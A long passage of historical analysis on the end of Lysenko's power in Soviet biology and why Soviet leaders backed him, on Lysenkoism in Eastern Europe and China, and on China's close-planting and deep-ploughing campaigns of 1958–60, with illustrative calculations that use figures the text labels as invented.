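While Lysenko controlled the agricultural institutes, geneticists found places in institutes outside his control. In 1956–57 the USSR Academy of Sciences opened genetics laboratories inside its physics institutes. The directors could easily justify this because a country testing nuclear weapons needed people who understood how radiation damages chromosomes. Nikolai Dubinin set up a laboratory of radiation genetics at the Institute of Biophysics. Iosif Rapoport, the only one of the eight defenders of genetics in 1948 who never recanted, resumed his work on chemical mutagenesis at the Institute of Chemical Physics. Sos Alikhanian, who had recanted immediately, later joined the Institute of Atomic Energy under Igor Kurchatov, the head of the atomic bomb project.

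Plant breeders such as Pavel Luk'ianenko had protected their work by calling it Michurinist, which gave Lysenko the credit for their wheat. Geneticists who worked under the heading of radiation biology or chemical physics brought credit to the physics institutes instead, so their results gave officials no reason to think better of Lysenko.

In 1957 the Academy of Sciences founded the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, about 2,800 kilometres east of Moscow, with Dubinin as its first director. The institute was part of the academy's new Siberian branch, run by the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev. Khrushchev objected to Dubinin, who soon lost the post, but the institute survived under Dmitrii Belyaev. Belyaev had begun an experiment to breed silver foxes for tameness, which he could present as research for the fur industry.

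Universities took longer to restore genetics. At Leningrad two advocates of genetics, Armen Takhtadzhian and Kirill Zavadskii, headed the biology faculty in turn from 1953 to 1955 and brought back some of the people the university had dismissed. Mikhail Navashin began lecturing on genetics there in 1955. Mikhail Lobashev, who had lost his chair to Turbin in 1948, took over the lectures and in 1963 published the first Soviet genetics textbook since the August session 15 years earlier.

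### The Nuzhdin vote

In June 1964 the general assembly of the Academy of Sciences met to elect new members. One candidate for full membership was Nikolai Nuzhdin, who had worked at the Institute of Genetics since 1935. He was one of Lysenko's main spokesmen abroad and had defended him in *Nature* in 1950 and in a public debate with the British biologist Julian Huxley in Karachi in 1954. The academy's biologists had already approved his candidacy, and the assembly usually confirmed such choices.

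The biochemist Vladimir Engelhardt, Tamm and Andrei Sakharov spoke against Nuzhdin. Sakharov blamed Lysenko for the "shameful backwardness of Soviet biology" and for the dismissal, arrest and even death of many real scientists. He said Nuzhdin's supporters shared that responsibility. The members voted by secret ballot, and by most accounts more than 100 opposed Nuzhdin and about two dozen supported him.

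Sakharov could say this because of his work on weapons. In June 1948, two months before the session that banned genetics, Tamm formed a group at the Lebedev Physics Institute in Moscow to design a hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov joined it as a junior researcher, according to *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*. The Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1953. Sakharov also had a professional interest in genetics, because he had tried to calculate how many people the fallout from nuclear tests would harm. Olshansky attacked him in a farming newspaper, but a geneticist who gave the same speech would have risked losing his laboratory.

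The election rules of the Academy of Sciences also helped defeat Lysenko's candidate. In 1948 the government had packed VASKhNIL by appointing 35 members without an election. The Academy of Sciences elected its own members, most of whom were not biologists and did not depend on Lysenko for money or posts. A secret ballot let them reject his candidate anonymously. But the vote could not affect the farms. Lysenko kept his institute, his farm and his access to Khrushchev, who was furious and threatened to reorganise the academy.

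### The inquiry at Gorki Leninskie

The Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964, mostly for reasons unrelated to biology. Keldysh, who had signed the 1955 letter and was now president of the Academy of Sciences, announced that no one was exempt from scientific criticism any longer. Early in 1965 the academy sent a commission under the agricultural economist A. I. Tulupnikov to Lysenko's experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie, outside Moscow. Visitors had seen the branching wheat there in 1948, but by the 1960s the farm was best known for cows that gave unusually rich milk.

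Lysenko had bred the cattle by crossing large dairy cows with Jersey bulls, a small breed whose cows give less milk but with much more fat per litre. Geneticists expected the fat content to fall in later generations as the share of Jersey ancestry fell. Lysenko claimed that it would stay high if the calves came from large, well-fed mothers, because the embryo would then develop in the direction of the Jersey parent. Relying on this claim, other farms used his crossbred bulls on their own herds.

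The commission examined the farm's breeding, milk, feeding and crop records and its accounts. It found that the milk yield per cow had fallen considerably over the previous ten years. The method had looked successful because the farm fed its cows generously and got rid of those with low-fat milk. The crossbred bulls had also lowered milk yields in other herds.

With invented figures, it is easy to see how culling could hide the expected decline. Suppose the milk of the large breed contains 3.5 per cent fat and Jersey milk 5.5 per cent, and that a cow's expected fat content depends on the share of Jersey ancestry, p:

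expected fat content = 3.5 + 2p per cent

A half-Jersey cow then averages 4.5 per cent and a quarter-Jersey cow 4.0. Individual cows vary, say with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the farm keeps only the best quarter of its quarter-Jersey cows, they will average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, or

4.0 + 1.27 × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 per cent

which is the same as in the previous generation. A visitor who tested every cow in the barn would find no decline. An inspector would need the records of the cows that had left, which make up three-quarters of the generation. Unreturned questionnaires may have flattered vernalization in the same way.

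The percentage of fat was also a poor measure of what the country needed, because breeding for richer milk can leave people with less milk and less butter. A cow that gives 6,000 kilograms of milk a year at 3.5 per cent fat produces 210 kilograms of butterfat, while one that gives 4,400 kilograms at 4.5 per cent produces 198.

The farm's good harvests could also be explained by its machinery, fertiliser and electricity, which it had more of than ordinary farms of its size. Lysenko had not run proper controls to separate their effect from that of his methods. Officials who toured the farm saw healthy crops and fat cattle, and had little reason to ask how a neighbouring farm would have done with the same supplies.

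The academy published the findings later in 1965. Lysenko lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics, which the academy soon closed and replaced with a new Institute of General Genetics under Dubinin. The commission's methods were routine, and any competent livestock specialist could have applied them in 1955, but nobody could send one to examine Lysenko's records until he lost his protector.

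### What the authorities left alone

Lysenko kept his title of academician and his work at the farm until he died in 1976. His followers continued to run VASKhNIL, along with departments and faculties in agricultural colleges and several universities, where they trained new supporters. Lobanov became president of VASKhNIL for a second time in 1965 and stayed until 1978. Stoletov was minister of higher education in the Russian republic until 1972.

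The authorities allowed biologists to teach genetics but discouraged them from explaining why it had disappeared. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of the affair that Soviet publishers could not print, so readers passed around typed copies. After an English translation came out in 1969, the state confined him to a psychiatric hospital for a time, and later barred him from returning from a research visit to London. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* adds that Mark Popovsky, Valery Soyfer and the geneticist Raissa Berg suffered similarly for trying to record what happened. Much of what historians now know about Lysenko comes from these exiles.

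Borinskaya and colleagues date the end of this tacit ban to the mid-1980s, while the history of human genetics puts it around 1990. *Pravda* printed the 1955 letter, with cuts, in January 1989. The silence presumably protected the party more than Lysenko, who was long dead by then. A full account would have had to include the Central Committee's approval of his report in 1948 and the backing he received from two party leaders.

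In 2014 two books tried to restore Lysenko's reputation. Pyotr Kononkov, a vegetable grower who had studied under Lysenko, published *Two Worlds, Two Ideologies* with money from a programme of the Russian Ministry of Culture. He credited Lysenko with saving the country from famine and called geneticists traitors to the nation. Lev Zhivotovsky's *The Unknown Lysenko* had more scientific weight because he was a biostatistician at the Institute of General Genetics. He argued that the geneticists were partly to blame for what happened in 1948 and that Lysenko was a pioneer of epigenetics. In 2015 the entomologist Anatolii Shatalkin called the August 1948 session a destructive pogrom but blamed it on party ideologists, British and American scientists and the US State Department.

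Epigenetics is the study of changes in gene activity that cells pass on when they divide, without any change in the DNA sequence. Vernalization is an example. In thale cress, the plant in which biologists understand it best, prolonged cold shuts down a gene that blocks flowering, and the gene stays off as the plant grows. The plant resets the gene when it forms seed, so its descendants do not inherit the effect. Some epigenetic changes in plants last for several generations, but they act on genes, whose existence Lysenko denied, and they do not show that plants inherit whatever adaptation a breeder tries to train into them.

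Russian geneticists and historians replied at length. The Leningrad-trained geneticist Sergei Inge-Vechtomov called his review "The book, after which I want to wash my hands". Borinskaya and colleagues accuse Zhivotovsky of ignoring facts and distorting quotations. They are on one side of the dispute, and Borinskaya works at Zhivotovsky's institute, but their main example is easy to check. Zhivotovsky wrote that geneticists in the 1920s thought genes predetermined every trait and the environment merely fed the organism, but those geneticists' distinction between genotype and phenotype shows that they did not think this.

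Borinskaya and colleagues link the revival to nostalgia for Stalin and hostility to the West. They also note that Lysenko's defenders all studied from Lysenkoist textbooks and began their careers in institutes that his followers controlled. If they are right, leaving these people in their posts after 1964 helped produce the books of fifty years later. In the same years, officials tried to take the main building and some experimental stations from Vavilov's old Institute of Plant Industry, but the institute kept the building.

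### Evidence, physicists or a new leader

Konstantinov's yield figures provided good evidence against Lysenko's farming methods in 1935, but that evidence took thirty years to have its full effect. The career of Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to see cells form from unstructured matter, suggests that political support caused the delay. She relied on her contacts with party leaders, including Stalin, and on her alliance with Lysenko. By 1952 Soviet researchers were planning more than 70 projects on her ideas. She had also recommended bathing in soda as a treatment for old age, and Aleksandrov recalls that soda began to disappear from the shops.

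Critics refuted Lepeshinskaia within about three years of the *Botanical Journal* articles. She had claimed, for example, that the nucleus of a sturgeon egg dissolves and later forms again. She made this mistake because she had not looked at enough slices of the egg. In 1953 T. I. Faleeva showed that an egg has to be cut into more than 200 slices to fit under a microscope, and that the nucleus appears in only one or two of them. Someone who looks at 20 random slices out of 200 has about an 81 per cent chance of missing a nucleus that appears in two.

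Any trained cytologist already knew that the nucleus was there. Aleksandrov thought the experiment worth doing only because officials and students had to be convinced. Evidence of this kind worked quickly against Lepeshinskaia after Stalin's death, but not against Lysenko, although he had at least as many critics and his errors did more damage. This is most likely because Lysenko had found a new protector and she had not.

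A change of leader was probably necessary to end Lysenko's power over farming, but it was not enough by itself. Khrushchev, who succeeded Stalin, also believed Lysenko's promises. Khrushchev's successors were less attached to Lysenko, and a well-organised body of scientists was telling them that he was a fraud. The physicists could not keep Lysenko from regaining the presidency of VASKhNIL in 1961, but they gave geneticists somewhere to work. With colleagues in Novosibirsk and Leningrad, they made it possible to rebuild genetics quickly once the politics changed. Without the laboratories, a textbook and Keldysh at the head of the Academy of Sciences, Lysenko might have lost his influence just as fast after Khrushchev fell in 1964, but few people would have been ready to replace what he had taught.

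## Why the Soviet leadership backed Lysenko: ideology or quick harvests

Konstantinov had shown by 1935 that vernalization added almost nothing to yields, yet Stalin and then Khrushchev protected Lysenko for nearly thirty more years. Historians disagree about why. Some stress Marxist doctrine and Stalin's own ideas about heredity. Others stress the government's need for grain, the way it ran its science, or the quarrels among scientists. A leader may back a false theory because he believes it or because it promises him what he wants, so the answer affects how much blame falls on the government's goals and how much on its beliefs about the world.

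### Marxist doctrine and Stalin's own views

Borinskaya and colleagues write that Stalin himself held Lamarckian views, and that a theory in which the environment remakes living things suited his hopes of transforming nature and people. As early as 1906–07, in the article series *Anarchism or Socialism?*, he wrote that neo-Darwinism was giving way to neo-Lamarckism.

Marxism in general is a weaker explanation. In *Soviet Marxism and Biology*, Joravsky (1963) reviewed what Marxists had written about heredity before Lysenko and found no settled view. In the 1920s, between fifty and a hundred Soviet biologists joined groups that discussed their subject from a Marxist standpoint. Most began as Lamarckists, but by the end of the decade most, like biologists abroad, had accepted genetics. By then the leading Soviet philosophers were willing to endorse genetics as Marxist. In 1930 Prezent, who had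 not yet joined Lysenko, told a national congress of biologists that Marxism and genetics were in harmony.

The party then demanded a new biology based on dialectical materialism, its official philosophy of nature. At a meeting in March 1931, Marxist biologists condemned both Lamarckism and genetics, but none could say what should replace them. Lysenko and Prezent eventually supplied an answer. Borinskaya and colleagues date their partnership to 1932, Joravsky to 1933 or 1934, and deJong-Lambert and Krementsov to 1934. The order to vernalize came before all of these dates.

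Soviet policy in the 1920s suggests that ideology was not the main reason the leadership backed Lysenko. The government was already Marxist, but it was under less pressure to produce grain, and it paid for Vavilov's expeditions and institutes. However, Stalin tightened his control over intellectual life in the same years in which he collectivised the farms, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of ideology from that of the need for quick harvests.

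### The demand for grain

Joravsky attributes the leaders' support for Lysenko to his undeserved reputation as an agronomist. In August 1931, with yields falling after collectivization, the party issued a decree on new crop varieties. Joravsky gives the deadline as three or four years instead of the usual ten to twelve, while Soyfer gives it as four to five. The decree did not mention Marxist biology or genetic theory.

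Breeders needed so long mainly because the offspring of a cross do not breed true at first. First-generation plants carry two different copies of every gene in which their parents differ. Wheat normally pollinates itself, and each round of self-pollination halves the share of these genes that are still mixed, so in generation n the share is

(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

which is a half in the second generation and about 3 per cent in the sixth. A breeder who makes a cross in the first year and grows one generation a year reaches the sixth generation in the seventh year. The best lines then need several seasons of trials, and the winner has to be multiplied into enough seed for farms.

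Soyfer writes that Lysenko realised he could claim to fulfil the decree by rejecting genetics. If a few generations of suitable treatment can change a plant's heredity, breeders don't have to wait for hybrid lines to breed true.

The leaders' wish for quick harvests does not by itself explain why they kept Lysenko after harvests failed to improve. Joravsky argues that Stalin's philosophers ranked "practice" above theory and left the party's leaders to judge what had worked. The leaders had declared Lysenko's farming methods a success, so his biology had to be right, and anyone who doubted it was arguing against practice. Konstantinov's yield figures also came from practice, but under this rule they counted for less than the leaders' opinion. A review of Joravsky's later book, *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), credits him with demolishing the idea that Lysenkoism was inherently connected to Communist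 theory.

Khrushchev provides the best evidence for Joravsky's explanation, because he showed none of Stalin's interest in theories of heredity. In December 1961 he said that the party was not competent to judge biological questions, and the Central Committee took the same position in a dispute about cancer in August 1962. But in January 1963 the leadership backed Lysenko's supporters again, saying that his success in farming justified the support.

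Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, gives ideology a somewhat larger role in these years. He describes harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee at the end of Stalin's life, when official ideology was moving towards respect for scientific truthfulness. Under Khrushchev, that movement continued in nearly every other science, though he tried to reassert party-mindedness, the principle that scientists should follow the party. This attempt helps explain how Khrushchev could override the biologists, and Lysenko's promises of grain explain why he wanted to.

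### Class and the conditions of Soviet farming

The American biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, both Marxists, wanted to explain Lysenkoism without attributing it all to Stalin's personality. In *The Problem of Lysenkoism* (1976), they looked to class and the conditions of Soviet farming. Young (1978), in *Getting Started on Lysenkoism*, praised them for going beyond the usual account, in which politics intrudes on science from outside. A hostile Swarajya article, *How Richard Lewontin Allowed His Marxist Obsession to Diminish the Scientist*, quotes their warning: "Unless Marxism examines its failures, they will be repeated."

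Some evidence supports this approach. Frost had destroyed millions of hectares of winter wheat just before Lysenko became famous, so his remedy addressed a real problem. In 1928 the state tried mining engineers for sabotage at Shakhty, which opened a campaign against "bourgeois specialists". According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, this campaign and a shortage of qualified staff sped up Lysenko's promotion. Officials had political reasons to prefer Lysenko, a peasant's son, to Vavilov, whose father had owned a factory.

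But class alone cannot explain why the leadership chose Lysenko, because the Soviet Union had other agronomists from peasant families, and his promises set him apart from them. Class probably had more effect on how officials treated his critics, since it gave them a reason to discount what trained specialists said about the method's weaknesses.

### Scientists who helped him up

Roll-Hansen argues in *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* (2010) that Lysenko rose partly through ordinary science. In the early 1930s his work on how temperature affects plant development interested scientists at home and abroad. Vavilov featured Lysenko's methods prominently in a treatise on plant breeding that he edited in 1935, and still defended him vigorously in scientific debates that summer. The government was expanding agricultural research so quickly that institutes could not maintain the usual standards of qualification.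 Roll-Hansen also asks whether Marxist philosophy, by questioning the line between facts and values, encouraged scientists as well as politicians to believe what they hoped was true.

If he is right, the leaders did not at first ignore expert advice. The four specialists had asked for trials in 1929, but Vavilov, the country's best-known plant scientist, was recommending Lysenko. The government's demand for useful results had therefore affected both what it wanted to hear and what its advisers told it.

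This account best fits the years before 1936. In December 1936, at a week-long session of VASKhNIL, leading geneticists and breeders including Vavilov and Konstantinov criticised Lysenko's theories and experiments in detail. The government gave genetics more money afterwards, but it also made Lysenko president of VASKhNIL in 1938. By then, following the experts would have meant dropping him. Turney, in *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of Roll-Hansen's book on the affair, suggests that planned science turns into the policing of thought only under rather special conditions; the Great Purge was certainly one of these.

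### What Stalin cut from the speech of 1948

The clearest evidence of Stalin's own thinking is his editing of Lysenko's report to the August session. According to Medvedev, Malenkov sent the draft to Stalin's dacha on 23 July, four days before Lysenko came to the Kremlin for approval. The historian Kirill Rossianov studied the edits in *Editing Nature* (1993). Stalin struck out claims that all science has a class nature and, according to Roll-Hansen, systematically removed the references to "bourgeois science". Medvedev gives the draft's title as "On the Situation in Soviet Biological Science", but the published title omits "Soviet".

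Historians who stress ideology can point out that Stalin himself corrected a theoretical text, and that the published version still divides biology into materialist and idealist camps. Joravsky's side can reply that Stalin removed the claim that would have made Lysenko's biology the science of one class. Some Marxists later defended a form of that claim, including Levins (1981), who argued in *Class Science and Scientific Truth* that all science is class science and that it also discovers real truths about the world.

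Roll-Hansen concludes that Stalin thought Lysenko's theory was true for capitalists as well as communists, and expected scientists abroad to accept it in time. This would explain why the government quickly published the proceedings in English and German, even though they showed foreign readers how it had silenced its geneticists. Stalin would probably have kept the word "bourgeois" in Lysenko's speech if he had mainly wanted a Cold War weapon. The published speech was still hostile to the West, however, with complaints about "reactionary biology abroad".

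Roll-Hansen's reading seems the most convincing, and it implies that Stalin understood the world less accurately in 1948 than a cynical explanation would suggest. If Stalin thought science was valid for everyone, he had no good reason to dismiss American maize yields on the ground that Americans had measured them. Stalin's edits cannot explain why officials first promoted Lysenko, since he made them 17 years after the order to vernalize.

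### Rival scientists and the Cold War

The Cold War helps explain why the ban came in 1948. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov describe how the geneticist Anton Zhebrak, who had gained influence in government during the war, asked British and American colleagues in 1945 to open a "second front" against Lysenko. These colleagues published more than a dozen reviews and articles and a book-length critique of Lysenko's research, and Soviet officials took notice. In the summer of 1947, Soviet foreign policy turned from cooperation to confrontation, and Lysenko's allies used these contacts to discredit Zhebrak and Nikolai Dubinin.

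Lysenko's side also changed its slogans when politics required it. In 1936 he and his followers called genetics a fascist science. After the Soviet Union signed its pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939, Lysenko dropped the charge, while the geneticists had to say less about how strongly their British and American colleagues opposed fascism. Both sides could evidently adapt ideological language to win the party's support. The geneticists sought that support too, and the conference of October 1939 took place because a group of them had written to Andrei Zhdanov.

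Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, compares biology with the other fields of scholarship in which the party claimed ideological successes between 1947 and 1951: philosophy, linguistics, physiology and political economy. He argues that the debates in these fields followed the rituals of criticism and self-criticism that the party used at its own meetings, and that the outcome often depended on how the participants played their parts. In June 1947 the party summoned philosophers to criticise a textbook by Georgii Aleksandrov, its head of propaganda, and they had to guess what was wrong with it.

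Nikolai Marr's followers had a revolutionary, anti-Western theory of language that could have taken over linguistics as Lysenko's theory took over biology. Instead, in 1950 the party silenced them and restored the comparative method that linguists used internationally. A general policy of replacing Western science with a Soviet kind would not explain both outcomes, or why physics escaped a similar takeover. The usual explanation for physics is the atomic bomb. Roll-Hansen adds that physics had a well-established theoretical tradition, while genetics was young and controversial.

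Kojevnikov's account probably fits linguistics better than biology, because Stalin had promised Lysenko the party's support in October 1947, nine months before the August session. The scientists' rivalry did make Lysenko's mistakes harder to correct. Foreign biologists knew much about these mistakes, but after 1947 a Soviet scientist who repeated foreign criticisms risked looking disloyal.

### The doctrine in Eastern Europe

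After August 1948, almost all socialist countries required their schools and universities to teach Michurinist biology. Borinskaya and colleagues summarise historians' findings on how it fared.

| Country | Reception |
|---|---|
| East Germany | Little support; Georg Schneider was almost alone in trying to show that axolotls inherit acquired traits |
| Hungary | Open criticism from 1953 |
| Poland | The authorities imposed it; articles in its favour disappeared from the press after 1956 |
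| Czechoslovakia | Most biologists had a low opinion of it by the late 1950s |
| Bulgaria | The authorities began to persecute geneticists |
| Romania | It survived until the mid-1960s |

These governments all professed Marxism and all wanted larger harvests, so neither fact explains the differences between them. The dates suggest that obedience to Moscow mattered more. Hungarian critics spoke up in 1953, the year Stalin died, and Polish support for Lysenko faded from 1956, when Khrushchev denounced Stalin. Khrushchev still backed Lysenko in 1956, so a government that believed in the farming methods could have kept them without offending Moscow.

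Local scientists also had some room to resist. In a thesis on the Genetic Institute of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, Szabo finds that the institute seemed to hold out against the doctrine until Lysenko fell in 1964–65. In Japan, where Soviet officials could not impose Lysenko's ideas, scientists discussed them seriously until the mid-1950s, partly out of hostility to the United States and hope for better harvests.

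### How a deadline can select a false belief

Joravsky's and Roll-Hansen's explanations are compatible if the demand for speed helped determine which beliefs officials adopted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry asks 1,000 plant scientists how soon they can deliver a new variety, which would actually take 12 years. The 950 careful scientists give estimates averaging 12 years, with a standard deviation of 3. The other 50 are careless or dishonest, and their estimates average 4 years, with a standard deviation of 1. The ministry funds everyone who promises to meet its deadline.

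| Deadline | Careful scientists funded (average) | Careless scientists funded (average) | Careless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 240 | 50 | 17% |
| 4 years | 3.6 | 25 | 87% |

Careless scientists make up 5 per cent of the applicants but, with the shorter deadline, nearly nine-tenths of the people whom the ministry pays and listens to. The ministry can do this without any opinion about genetics, because it looks only at the dates. The successful applicants then have to explain why everyone else is so slow, and they can claim that the slow scientists have the wrong theory of heredity.

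In this example, either a longer deadline or some knowledge of breeding would have protected the ministry. An official who knew how long a cross takes to breed true would have distrusted a four-year promise. Lysenko's rise in the early 1930s therefore seems to have resulted from both the target and the beliefs.

By 1948 a longer deadline might not have saved genetics. Stalin, who had always leaned towards Lamarckism, by then defended the theory as true and corrected its wording himself. Khrushchev's support depended more on the promise of grain, so honest yield figures might have changed his mind. But for most of Khrushchev's time in power, Lysenko and his allies controlled the academy that should have collected those figures.

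## Close planting and deep ploughing in China, 1958–1960

In 1958 Chinese officials began ordering peasants to plant crops closer together and to dig their fields far deeper than usual. Lysenko still had Khrushchev's protection in Moscow, but China had permitted genetics again since 1956. This did not prevent the orders.

### Michurinist biology in China, 1948–1956

According to Schneider's *Michurinist Biology in the People's Republic of China, 1948-1956* (2012), Michurinist biology reached China in 1948. Two Soviet propaganda agencies exported it, and China's agriculture ministry spread it through translations, publications and lectures by Soviet visitors. One translator, whose book came out in Beijing in 1950, worked from Theodosius Dobzhansky's English version of Lysenko's text, which was made for Western biologists. In 1952 the Chinese state gave the doctrine a monopoly.

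Le Tianyu, the veteran communist who led the ministry's campaign (Schneider spells his surname Luo), had already won a similar dispute without Lysenko's help. Schmalzer's *Red Revolution, Green Revolution* (2016) describes how he headed a biology department in the early 1940s at Yan'an, the party's wartime base. The base was under blockade, and Le had set up a factory that made sugar from local beets with handmade equipment. He objected to foreign textbooks and sent his students to learn from peasants how to make dyes and medicines from local plants. Xu Teli, who ran the institute, thought students needed basic science first. Le had prevailed by early 1943, after a party campaign against "bourgeois" intellectuals. Some Chinese communists therefore had their own reasons to prefer peasant practice to foreign theory well before they read Lysenko.

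Colleagues accused Le of political errors in 1952, but Lysenkoism kept its monopoly for four more years. Geneticists, most of whom had trained in the West, could not use their skills to improve Chinese crops, according to the thesis *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics*. In 1956 Mao called for "a hundred schools" of thought to contend, and at his prompting the two camps met that August in the port of Qingdao. According to a geneticist's account on MaizeGDB, a database for maize researchers, both sides were to argue in the same room, and nobody was allowed to call anyone an American spy. Several prominent geneticists and the Lysenkoists' leader stayed away.

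Schneider dates the parity of the two schools from that year. The Michurinists kept their posts and could still publish, and in 1959 one of them surveyed a decade of their achievements in a Chinese biology journal. Parity did little for farming, because agronomists could know that rice plants shade each other without believing in genes, but still needed to be able to report a bad harvest without being punished.

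### The Anti-Rightist Campaign

In 1957 Mao turned on the people who had accepted his invitation to speak freely. The party labelled about half a million people "rightists", including many scientists, teachers and officials, and many of those labelled lost their jobs or went to labour camps. Schmalzer (2019) writes in *China's Great Leap Famine* that anyone who doubted the Great Leap Forward the following year risked the same label, sometimes with fatal results.

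The campaign reached the villages that summer as "socialist education". In August the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, reported on a county in Shanxi where 90 per cent of collective farm members had complained that they were short of grain. After education and discussion, only 10 per cent still thought so. The newspaper treated this as proof that the shortage had been a problem of "thought". The change is better evidence that people had learned not to complain, and officials who relied on such surveys could not have known how much food the county had.

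Matten, a historian writing for the website *The Mao Era in Objects*, describes a Soviet plough with two wheels and two shares that Chinese factories copied in the mid-1950s. It worked on sandy or light clay soils but not on terraces and small plots, and it was too expensive for a single household. Mao's 1956 programme for agriculture called for six million within three to five years. Factories made 1.7 million in 1956, and many hung unused on farmhouse walls. Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Liu Shaoqi, another senior leader, warned against rushing ahead.

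The peasants who stopped using their ploughs had in effect tested them on a very large scale, and for a while officials accepted the result. But the Anti-Rightist Campaign weakened Zhou's position, and in early 1958 Mao set out to "restore the reputation" of the plough across the country, although the terraces were still too narrow for it.

### The Eight-Point Charter

In January 1956 the government had listed twelve measures for raising farm output. Mao condensed them into eight Chinese characters, which became the Eight-Point Charter of 1958. Schmalzer notes that the formula resembles a kind of fortune-telling popular in the villages, which also uses eight characters. The table's second column follows the wording of the poster archive's page *Eight-Point Charter of Agriculture (1958)*.

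| Character | Measure | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| *tu* | Soil improvement | Sound in general, but in 1958 it mainly meant deep ploughing, which was often harmful |
| *fei* | Fertilizer | Sound, though officials demanded quantities that took enormous labour to collect and spread |
| *shui* | Water conservancy | Sound, but crash building programmes took workers from the fields |
| *zhong* | Better seed | Sound |
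| *mi* | Close planting | Useful where fields were too thinly sown, and harmful at the densities ordered |
| *bao* | Plant protection | Mostly sound, except that the 1958 campaign to kill sparrows also removed a predator of insects |
| *guan* | Field management | Sound |
| *gong* | Tool reform | Sound in principle; officials distributed many tools that did not work |

According to Jones and Poleman's *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in Communist China*, communes made and distributed some 4.5 million simple rice transplanters in 1960 before anyone in authority recognised that they were impractical.

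Most of the charter was ordinary good farming, which made the bad parts harder to detect. If extra manure raised a field's yield by 20 per cent and crowding the plants lowered it by 15 per cent, a commune that did both would harvest 2 per cent more than before (1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02). The manager would credit all eight points for the gain, although manure without crowding would have raised the harvest by 20 per cent. Four plots would have been enough to separate the two effects, one with neither measure, one with only manure, one with only crowding and one with both.

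The January 1956 list includes "practicing intensive cultivation" but does not mention close planting by name. By 1958 close planting was one of the eight essentials of Chinese farming.

### How many seedlings

The journalist Jasper Becker writes in *Hungry Ghosts* (1996), his history of the famine, that peasants in southern China usually planted about 1.5 million rice seedlings per hectare. He reports that officials ordered 6 to 7.5 million per hectare in 1958 and 12 to 15 million in 1959, and gave similar orders for wheat, cotton, sorghum and millet.

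The formula for crowded wheat on the steppe also gives a rough idea of what to expect in a paddy field, which is wetter and richer. This example uses invented figures: a lone rice plant would reach 30 grams, a square metre can support 900 grams, the first 0.3 grams of each plant carry no grain, and 40 per cent of the rest is grain. A seed weighs 25 milligrams.

| Seedlings per mu | Seedlings per m² | Grain (kg/ha) | Seed used (kg/ha) | Grain left after seed (kg/ha) |
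|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | 2,820 | 38 | 2,782 |
| 400,000 | 600 | 2,709 | 150 | 2,559 |
| 800,000 | 1,200 | 2,072 | 300 | 1,772 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 1,729 | 375 | 1,354 |

On these assumptions, quadrupling the seedlings reduces the farm's grain harvest by only 8 per cent, and a tenfold increase reduces it by about half. Good weather like that of 1958 could easily hide the smaller loss, and an official who saw no disaster at 400,000 seedlings might well have ordered 800,000 next.

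As with the wheat, disease and falling stems probably made real harvests smaller than the formula predicts. Becker reports that the crowded seedlings died. The formula also leaves out labour. Peasants transplanted rice by hand, so planting ten times as many seedlings took roughly ten times as long, unless they put more seedlings in each clump.

Bramall, in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, attributes the fall in grain output partly to dense planting and two other changes in cropping. Officials pushed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and to sow wheat on land that normally stored water over the winter. Farmers who gave up the stored water for a little wheat could lack enough water to plant rice in a dry spring.

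### How deep to dig

During the summer of 1958 officials promoted deep ploughing above everything else in the charter. Jones and Poleman quote a Chinese description of it as the "central technical measure for increasing agricultural output", and propagandists claimed it alone could multiply yields by up to five. Chinese farmers usually ploughed five or six inches deep, about 14 centimetres. Officials generally ordered them to plough a foot deep or more, and in some places as much as ten feet.

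The model for deep ploughing was Changge, a county in Henan province. At a party congress in May 1958, its party secretary described how peasants there turned the soil about half a metre deep. Mao praised this as a great invention and told other counties to follow.

Few farms had machinery that could plough this deep, so people dug by hand. In Anguo county, near Beijing, officials reported that peasants working mostly with spades had prepared 66,000 acres (about 27,000 hectares) for winter wheat, to a depth of 1.2 to 1.5 feet. Digging one hectare to 41 centimetres, the middle of that range, means moving 4,100 cubic metres of earth. If a digger can move 5 cubic metres a day, which is a guess, that takes 820 days of work. A man with an ox might plough the same hectare to the usual depth in four days. The whole area would have needed about 22 million days of digging, or 220,000 people working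 for 100 days. The reported acreage may well be exaggerated, but even a quarter of it would have taken about 5.5 million days of labour away from other farm work.

Deep digging can also make the field worse. Most of a soil's organic matter and available nutrients are in the top layer. Suppose the top 15 centimetres contain 1.5 per cent organic matter and the soil below contains 0.5 per cent. If diggers mix everything down to 45 centimetres, the average falls to

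(15 × 1.5 + 30 × 0.5) / 45 ≈ 0.83 per cent

and if they turn the layers upside down, the seedlings start life in soil with 0.5 per cent. In a paddy field, deep digging may also break the hard layer beneath the mud that keeps the water in.

Officials tried to make up for this with manure, compost and pond mud. Jones and Poleman report official claims that farms applied an average of 60 tons per acre in 1958, ten times as much as in 1957, and that Anguo applied 150 tons per acre. Officials there expected to harvest 15 tons of wheat per acre as a result, about ten times the average in Denmark, which then had the world's highest wheat yields.

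Deeper ploughing helps where years of shallow ploughing have left a compacted layer, because breaking that layer lets roots go deeper and lets the soil store more rain. Farmers who do this today often use a blade that loosens the lower soil without bringing it to the surface. A county could have checked its soil for such a layer by digging a few holes.

### Model plots and a physicist's estimate

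Communes also set up demonstration plots called "Sputnik" fields, after the Soviet satellite. To fill some of these, peasants dug up nearly ripe rice from many fields and packed it into one just before inspectors arrived. If ten mu carry 400 jin of grain each (a jin is half a kilogram), moving all the plants into one mu gives a plot with 4,000 jin. The commune gains no grain and probably loses some in the move, but a visitor would see densely packed plants with heavy ears and conclude that close planting worked. According to Jones and Poleman, officials then commonly reported the yield of such plots as the average for all their land.

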